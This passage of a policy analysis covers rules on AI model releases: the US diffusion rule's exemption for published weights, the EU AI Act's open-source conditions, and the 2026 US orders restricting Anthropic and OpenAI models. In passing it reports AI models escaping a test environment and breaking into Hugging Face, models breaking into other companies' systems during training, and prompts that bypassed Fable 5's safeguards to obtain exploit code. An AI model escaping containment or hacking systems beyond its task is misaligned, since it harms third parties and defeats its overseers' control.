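The published-weights exemption followed advice from another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict the ones then available. In its *Recommendations*, the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted the government to set a danger threshold for each kind of risk and consider acting when a model crossed one. Possible actions included requiring a license before release, perhaps under existing export law.

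NTIA also said that because publication is irreversible, such a restriction could work only if the government acted after a closed model reached a capability and before an open model caught up. The agency called this interval the "policymaking runway". It added that the effectiveness of restrictions on weights would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones.

NTIA could not say whether open publication helped or hurt the United States abroad. Its *Geopolitical Considerations* describes how rival countries could build on American open models and save the chips and money they would have spent on training, which would undercut US chip controls. But developing countries with access to American open models might use those rivals' models less.

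Six months later the Bureau of Industry and Security favoured publication "for now". It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also listed benefits of open models: small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies had used the models to build some of the leading translation software, and governments could examine the risks for themselves.

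Critics thought the exemption left the rule with little effect. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay submitted to the online forum LessWrong, calls the control "largely symbolic" because it exempted every published model and would exempt more closed ones as open models improved. The essay is a weak source because the forum rejected it as machine-written and it misquotes the limit on retraining. Still, its main complaint resembles NTIA's concern about rivals building on American weights.

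The Bureau argued that controlling something freely available achieves nothing, because nobody would bother to steal or smuggle a closed model when they could download a better one. This is a good defence of exempting weaker closed models, but it doesn't apply to closed models that outperform the open ones despite using less training compute. It also explains why the Bureau did not try to control weights that were already public. In January 2025 the rule still covered the strongest closed models, which had no open substitute.

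But the argument does not justify letting a laboratory publish, without review, a model stronger than any already available. Before publication there is no substitute, so a licence requirement could still keep rivals from getting the model. The Bureau's only justification for exempting such a model was its judgement that the benefits outweighed the risks, which it based on open models being behind closed ones. It promised to keep monitoring the risks, but the rule included nothing that would automatically end the exemption if an open model took the lead. A licence requirement for publication might also have faced the free-speech objections that Bernstein had raised over encryption code.

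### Withdrawal before anyone had to comply

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the whole diffusion rule. The dispute had been mainly about chips, and Nvidia was among the companies that opposed the rule. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that seven Republican senators warned in April that the rule would push countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. That objection is weaker for weights than for chips, which have to be shipped. A company in an unlisted country could still download any American open model and use any closed one as a service.

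Nothing took the place of the provisions on weights when the department withdrew them. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that came out with the announcement, all about chips. The nearest any of them came to models was a warning that exporters might need a licence for chips if they knew that the model to be trained could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in an arms-embargoed country. The Bureau promised a replacement rule but, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes, gave neither a date nor any indication of its contents. In the meantime it would not enforce the old rule, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. (The department did use export controls against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.)

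The rule provides almost no evidence of how laboratories behave under a licence requirement for weights. It took effect on 13 January, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, so no company ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091. Training a frontier model takes months, so a laboratory could hardly have planned a new one around the rule in that time. At most, it could have changed how it released a model already in training.

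Laboratories also had good reason to wait. Gibson Dunn reported that by the end of January the new president had issued an order allowing the Commerce Department to postpone the rule. The firm still expected enough of the rule to survive that it told clients to start preparing. Some may have done so, or dropped plans to supply weights to a customer in an unlisted country, but such decisions rarely become public.

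Open releases from those months are even weaker evidence of the rule's effects, because their publishers needed no licence before, during or after it. Only developers who wanted to transfer large closed models abroad would have faced a new obligation, and in early 2025 few models were large enough for it to apply.

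## The EU AI Act's conditions for open models

The American diffusion rule would not have restricted published weights, however capable the model. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts open-source models from some duties, but the exemption does not cover the most capable ones. Developers do not need approval under the Act before releasing a model, but they must meet its conditions when they place the model on the EU market.

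These conditions apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video, unless it can do only a narrow range of tasks. A developer places a model on the market by offering it through an online service or uploading its weights to a public repository. The developer, rather than the website that hosts the file, is then responsible for the model.

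### The open-source exemption

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the basic duties as the law stood on 27 July 2026. They are mostly paperwork, and open-source models are exempt from some of it.

| Duty | Closed, no systemic risk | Open source, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
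| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is based on the idea that publishing a model's weights already discloses a good deal about it. Weights reveal little about the training data, though, so publishers must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data.

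The European Commission (2025) reads "free and open-source" strictly. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and pass on the model without paying. The publisher must release the weights and describe the model's architecture and use, but can keep the training data private. A licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to get a separate agreement. Meta's Llama licences require such an agreement from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so the models that Meta calls open source probably don't qualify. A publisher can sell optional support or a premium version and keep the exemption, as long as paid hosting isn't the only way to use the model.

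The exemption saves laboratories only a modest amount of work, because one that has just trained a model already has most of what goes into the documentation. It must still publish some information, including a training summary that could help copyright owners sue.

### The 10²⁵ presumption

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The exemption is justified by transparency, but publishing a dangerous model's weights does not make it less dangerous.

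According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model.

Developers are supposed to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. They can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but they carry the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as an argument, because it treats them as a way of managing a systemic risk that still exists.

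The "most advanced" standard rises as the best models improve. An open model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations but well behind the frontier has a reasonable case for exemption from the extra duties, and that case should become easier to make as the frontier advances. The American rule also had a moving standard, but it was set by the best open model, while the European one depends on the best model of any kind.

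Training operations are a crude measure of capability, and two open models from 2024 show how crude. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion word fragments with 37 billion parameters active at a time, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula in the American rule, a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.2% on MMLU, a test made of exam questions, and Llama 3.1 scored 84.5%, in figures collected by Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. The presumption therefore catches the weaker of the two. (Both came out before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply.)

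### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, require fixes, order recalls and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would have little effect on weights that people have already copied.

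Much of the news about delays to the Act concerns parts other than its conditions for open models. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the package was still under negotiation, noted that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The consolidated text of July 2026 shows no amendment to the open-source exemption or the 10²⁵ presumption.

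On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes supervision before then as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents foreign developers in the EU and so dealt with the office directly.

The office probably cannot do more than ask questions. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In July OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. It was hard to tell how the Act applied to the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that this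 exemption has limits, and that the Act may still cover a model that a company never releases. The Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service it sells to others.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details of compliance to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs can expect the Commission to check mainly whether it follows the Code, and may get a lower fine for a violation. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but it must explain how its own measures meet them and can expect more requests for information.

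The European Commission says that most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code. Its August 2025 list of signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused to sign, as PPC Land reported that July. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

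Özcan and colleagues note that the Code's main requests to publishers of weights are safeguards before publication, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

In the summer of 2026, about 190 organisations signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Meta signed this one. The large Chinese model developers again did not, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), which names Lenovo as the only Chinese-owned signatory.

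In early July 2025 the chief executive of Mistral, the leading European developer, joined other European company heads in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations, but within days Mistral committed to the Code. Its release terms then became more open. In 2024 it had published the weights of Mistral Large 2 under a research-only licence, which would not qualify for the exemption. In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3 under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use it commercially.

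The exemption is meant to reward that change, but it may have had little influence on Mistral's decision. Chinese laboratories were giving away strong models on equally generous terms, and customers had become reluctant to accept a research-only licence. If training the new model took more than 10²⁵ operations, Mistral gained nothing from the exemption.

### Licences that exclude the European Union

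Some publishers responded to European regulation by withholding models from the EU. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, it refused to license the multimodal versions to people living in the EU and companies based there. Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025, and it covered the whole family because all the Llama 4 models handle images.

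Data-protection law fits the details of Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal models from Europeans better than the AI Act does. In June 2024 the Irish data-protection regulator asked Meta to hold off training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Three months later Meta withheld the multimodal models but kept licensing the text-only ones to Europeans. These included the largest Llama 3.1, which was far above the AI Act's threshold and much bigger than the withheld models. A company trying to escape the Act would have held that one back first. The Act's duties for such models were also still a year away, though Meta may have wanted to avoid them too.

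Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, a Chinese open-weight model published in November 2024, excludes the EU. The licence gives no reason for the exclusion, so it is hard to attribute to any particular law.

Competition law has delayed AI products too. Apple held back a set of AI features for European iPhones in June 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act, and released them in the spring of 2025. These were features of a closed product, so the delay is weak evidence about open weights. The Commission opened its January 2026 investigation into sexualised images made with Musk's Grok under another law, the Digital Services Act. None of these cases is good evidence that the AI Act has driven open models out of Europe. The exclusions began before the Act's duties applied, and at least the largest one has a more likely cause.

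### A model of an openness rule

Qiu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Cornell, built a mathematical model of how an exemption for openness could change release decisions. A regulator announces a threshold of openness, θ, and a penalty, p, for falling short of it. The penalty stands for the cost of the duties that open models escape. A developer of a general model (the "generalist") and a company that adapts the model to one field (the "specialist") then act in three steps:

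1. They bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the revenue from whatever part of the model stays closed.
2. The generalist chooses how open to be, on a scale ω from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open).
3. The specialist decides how much to spend on fine-tuning, which raises the model's performance from α₀ to α₁.

Revenue equals final performance, α₁. An open model earns the generalist a benefit to its reputation, ε, in place of sales. The cost of running the model is c per unit of performance, and openness moves that cost from the generalist to the specialist. The payoffs are:

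- Generalist: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω), minus p if ω is below θ
- Specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

The second term in the specialist's payoff is the cost of fine-tuning, which rises steeply as ω approaches zero because people can do little with a model they can barely access. Maximising the payoff gives α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2, so more openness usually brings more improvement.

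The paper works through a weak model with α₀ = 0.1, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.1:

| | No rule | θ = 0.6, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (ω) | about 0 | 0.6 |
| Generalist's share (δ) | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Final performance (α₁) | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Generalist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 |

Both companies do better under the rule because the penalty makes the generalist's promise to stay open believable. They could agree on the same terms without the rule, but the generalist chooses whether to close the model after the share is agreed. If the specialist conceded a 97% share in return for openness and there were no penalty, the generalist could close the model and collect (0.97 − 0.05) × 0.1 = 0.092, more than the 0.058 from staying open, and leave the specialist with almost nothing. The penalty cuts the payoff from closing to 0.042, so the generalist stays open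 and never pays the penalty.

A generalist with a stronger model responds differently. With α₀ = 1 in the same payoffs, opening to 0.6 costs the generalist more than it brings in, even when δ = 1, so no penalty will make it comply. It stays closed and pays the penalty, or leaves the market if the penalty exceeds its whole profit, which is at most 0.95. If the threshold were 0.3, a generalist with δ = 1 would comply, but only if the penalty exceeded about 0.53.

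The paper's main result is that a model's baseline performance determines which instrument works. For a weak model, a small penalty is enough, and the regulator can increase openness by raising the threshold, within limits. For a strong model, raising the threshold achieves nothing unless the penalty is already heavy, and setting both too high drives the model off the market.

Qiu and colleagues give the penalty at which the generalist is indifferent between complying and not complying as θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁. This formula needs correcting because its derivation uses the same final performance for the open and closed models, although fine-tuning makes them different. In the worked case, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.195, but the generalist already complies at a penalty of 0.05. Comparing the two payoffs directly gives a threshold of about 0.034. The correction does not change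 the qualitative result.

The paper's real-world evidence is weaker. It shows that better AI models tended to be more closed, but it lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 as closed even though anyone could download their weights. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their formal model also leaves out rival generalists and treats openness as harmless. Other formal models cover competition between developers and governments.

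### What the exemption rewards

In the theoretical model, a generalist avoids the penalty by being open, regardless of its AI model's capabilities. But under the AI Act, a developer with a systemic-risk model has the full set of duties whether or not it publishes the weights, so the penalty doesn't favor either choice. If anything, the duties discourage publishing such models, because it is harder to show that a model is safe to release when nobody can withdraw it.

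Below the threshold, the exemption only weakly favours openness. It saves a developer from preparing two sets of documents and, if the developer is based outside the EU, the cost of a representative. A company with a profitable closed model won't give it away for that. The exemption could matter to a developer who was going to publish anyway and is choosing between a fully open licence and one with commercial restrictions, as Mistral was. Most publishers would probably have made the same choice without it.

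The compute threshold could also affect how developers train. A laboratory that expects to finish slightly above 10²⁵ operations has a reason to stop short or use more efficient methods. The total includes operations used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards, but not those used to generate synthetic data that is already public. A developer can therefore lower its total by training on outputs that someone else has published. The Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk if it turns out to be as capable as the leading models.

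### Foreign suppliers

A developer can't escape the Act by moving abroad if it still serves the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Act covers companies outside the EU that place models on its market, including by offering them for download. A French laboratory that moved to California and kept its European customers would have the same duties as before. This removes the most obvious form of displacement. Developers who want to avoid the duties would have to give up the EU market, or publish there and ignore the rules.

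The guidelines address the first of these. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a systemic-risk model, publishes it, and clearly excludes any distribution or use in the EU. If a German company nevertheless builds the model into a product and sells it in Germany, the Commission would treat that company as the model's provider. The company would have all the duties of a frontier laboratory, even though it lacks the laboratory's knowledge of how the model was made. Without the exclusion, the laboratory would be the provider. The German company would become one only if it changed the model substantially, which under the guidelines means using more than a third as much compute as the original training.

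The effect of an exclusion therefore depends heavily on its wording. Tencent's blanket exclusion probably shifts the duties to whoever brings the model into Europe, but Meta's may not. Meta's Llama 3.2 terms refused licences to European companies but let Europeans use products that other companies had built with the model, so the terms are hard to call a clear exclusion of use in the EU.

Ignoring the rules is a bigger problem for the Commission, because much of the supply of open weights comes from China. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* says that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and that Mistral's models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones. The Commission has the most leverage over companies with business to lose in Europe, such as Alibaba. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's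 Qwen models into its product-design software, under an expanded partnership with Alibaba's cloud business. A laboratory that uploads weights and sells nothing in Europe has far less reason to respond to the AI Office, and European companies can keep downloading its models.

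## US government control of model releases in summer 2026

In June 2026 the US government twice restricted who could use a new frontier model, without needing a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that led the company to withdraw two models it had launched three days earlier. On 26 June OpenAI released its new model to only about 20 companies at the government's request. Most of these restrictions had ended by 9 July. In August officials finished a framework for reviewing later models but refused to publish it.

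### From Mythos Preview to the executive order

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. The Information reported that Anthropic shared the model only with selected partners, not the public. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, traces the president's executive order on AI to this announcement.

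President Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The postponement reportedly followed calls from technology executives and from David Sacks, formerly the president's chief adviser on AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. For a laboratory 120 days ahead of its nearest substitute, the cut from 90 days to 30 reduced the largest possible loss from three quarters of its lead to one quarter.

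Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. The order mentions no other danger that would qualify a model. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not limit how long the public waits after that.

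The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing only stops officials from treating that section of the order as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, including export control.

### What the 12 June order barred

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including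 Anthropic's foreign employees.

The government has not published the letter, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed its main effect when he withdrew it. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he lifted a licence requirement for exports of the models, including "deemed exports". A deemed export is the sharing of controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's own country.

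The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a Canadian engineer working in Seattle. A billing address or the location of an internet connection can show that a customer is abroad, but not what nationality they hold. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company switched off both models for everyone that night, including American customers. Its older models stayed available.

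The June order was much stricter than the abandoned 2025 rule for model weights because it cut off foreign customers' access to closed models as a service, which the 2025 rule had allowed.

The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never used one against all foreigners. It is also unusual to apply a power over weapons of mass destruction to finding flaws in software, though outsiders can't judge the department's reasoning without seeing the letter.

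### Why the government lifted the order

The trouble began with a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, foreigners could get everything the order denied them elsewhere. Sellers of encryption software used to raise the same objection.

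Anthropic had an obvious interest in judging the flaw to be minor. The government could also answer that it was worried about future bypasses. One gap in Fable 5's safeguards might point to larger ones that would let users reach the abilities of Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model. Anthropic itself rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

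But that worry is hard to reconcile with how the dispute ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A filter for one technique does little against undiscovered ones. Anthropic says testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Either the original flaw was minor or the fix was incomplete, unless officials learned something in those two weeks that they haven't disclosed.

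Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help officials test them, computing power for government research, and quick warnings about serious bypasses. Some of this continued earlier work, and the company did not describe any of it as a condition for lifting the order.

In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic and the government were already fighting over the Department of War's February decision to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which led some people to suspect that the Commerce Department had singled Anthropic out.

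### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials about a month before the model's launch, so the company was cooperating before the order against Anthropic. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. Two days later, OpenAI gave a small group of companies access to it.

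Accounts differ on whether the government approved the list of companies or only received it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved around 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, likewise wrote that customers first needed clearance. OpenAI kept the final choice if it only shared the list, but this was release licensing if officials had to approve each company. Most of the reporting supports the second reading.

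The government's reason was security. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, had raised concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Officials thought a limited initial release would let intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

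OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6 to be below the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The company still gave uncertainty about the model's abilities as one reason for a phased release. It objected to the government's part in the process and did not want it to become the long-term default, but accepted it as the best route to a general release within weeks.

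CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. The administration cleared it on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and OpenAI released it broadly the next day. By then, about six weeks had passed since officials first saw the model, although OpenAI would have spent part of that time on its own tests anyway.

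### The framework of August

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They had finished by 3 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and went through it with selected companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. The order classifies only the hacking test and the threshold, so officials could have published the rest. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and ongoing changes to the document.

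Most public information about the process comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that during the review, which can last up to 30 days, a developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several offices share the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Tests of these models are more informative because the safeguards are already in place, but the company has less work left to do while it waits.

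The storage rules respond to a real danger. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet in five days, according to Hugging Face's analysis, reported in Mitchell's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). A rule about releases alone could not have prevented this, because the models were still in testing. Yet the framework includes no process for companies to report such incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

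According to the same report, even the companies that attended relied on memory for the framework's contents. Smaller laboratories knew less, and Nolan (2026) reported their complaints in Fortune, along with critics' warning that Washington might be quietly deciding who got a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview.

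A company that knows the terms can plan its launch around them, while a newcomer may discover late that its model needs a review. The framework appears to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, so the largest laboratories will face most of the reviews. A newcomer is at a disadvantage once its models approach the threshold for review, because it doesn't know where that threshold is.

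Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents. In September the government released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed that they revealed very little. The government then declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement it had made with the group that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

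The testers' independence also came into doubt. By November, staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Technical staff can still disagree with the White House, but companies have less reason to trust that test results alone will decide when they can release a model.

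### Open weights and foreign models

The executive order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the August framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It leaves both of those terms vague. The framework also rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release, though this wording would still allow a review before publication.

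If the best open models remain months behind the best closed ones, excluding them from review reduces security only slightly. Officials seem to have left room to change course if that gap closes. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, mentions that open models might need a review later if their capabilities made a breakthrough. The exclusion may also have an economic motive. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, said the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

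Nvidia, a leading American publisher of open weights, had a clear interest in the exemption. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and the treasury secretary the week before officials presented the framework. The timing alone doesn't show that he influenced it.

One reason to include open models in the review is that nobody can recall them. Suppose two American laboratories finish equally dangerous models, and one sells access through its own service while the other lets anyone download the weights. Under the August terms, the government would review only the first model, even though its developer could still withdraw it. MacCarthy has argued for reviewing open weights too. As under the 2025 rule, a laboratory could also avoid review by publishing its model's weights, though this would seldom be profitable.

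Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open models to the framework. Nine days later the White House was reportedly preparing to do so, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026). No public confirmation followed. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as an unanswered question.

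In practice, the framework does not cover foreign developers. Press reports summarised by Xinhua describe the covered models as American, and the process is voluntary, so it depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. Officials have been considering separate measures against those models.

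Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese publishers a boost, but it's hard to see how exempting open models from review would do that. Chinese publishers would not submit their models in any case, so ending the exemption would slow only their American rivals. If the framework helps Chinese laboratories, it does so by delaying American closed models, and reviewing American open models too would help them more.

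### Whether the reviews are voluntary

The Center for American Progress, a centre-left institute, argues that the government created a licensing system in several steps, none of which would have been enough alone. Officials decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else can have it. The export order against Anthropic then showed other companies what might happen if they refused. The institute accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the lack of a statute, public rules and judicial review. It fears that a president could use such a system to reward allies, for example by giving one party's campaign early access to a model.

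Critics on the right also object to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify its tests but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, filed his own request for the document. Their complaints are about process, and neither man opposes testing itself in the remarks Mitchell quotes.

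Although Anthropic had just lost its best product, its position is closer to the centre-left institute's than one might expect. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear standards and technical evidence.

The administration argues that the order does not require participation and that the danger is real. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the American lead in AI. The Hugging Face break-in supports the claim that the danger is real, as does Anthropic's admission that its own models had broken into other companies' systems during training. Officials also kept the GPT-5.6 preview short and relaxed the Anthropic order within weeks, which would be surprising if they wanted to control releases indefinitely.

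A laboratory may have no sensible choice but to take part in a review that is legally voluntary. Suppose, for illustration, that taking part delays a launch by 10 days but lowers the chance of a later export order by 25 percentage points. The laboratory should take part if it expects such an order to do more harm than a 40-day delay (10 divided by 0.25). Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 19 days, so the harm would have reached that threshold only if the company had also suffered lasting damage, such as customers who did not come back. Xinhua reported that some in the industry saw a risk in bypassing the review.

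The government issued the export order even though Anthropic had worked with officials on the approach behind the executive order and the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. This complicates the idea that the government punishes laboratories for refusing to cooperate. A laboratory could reasonably conclude that taking part in tests offers little protection without explicit clearance from officials, which OpenAI waited for before its general release.

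In June, the government was licensing releases. Anthropic legally needed a licence to serve foreigners, and OpenAI let officials decide when it could serve the public. It is less clear whether the August framework works the same way, because no company is publicly known to have refused a review and released a covered model anyway.

### How long customers waited

The June restrictions lasted longer for some users than for others. The table compares each wait with the 120-day lead that the best closed models had over the best open ones in early 2026.

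| Model | Who waited | Dates | Days | Share of a 120-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All users | 12 June to 1 July | 19 | 16% |
| Mythos 5 | Selected US organisations | 12 June to between 26 and 30 June | 14–18 | 12–15% |
| Mythos 5 | Other partners, including foreign ones | 12 June to after 30 June | More than 18 | More than 15% |
| GPT-5.6 | Users outside the preview | 26 June to as late as 9 July | Up to 13 | Up to 11% |

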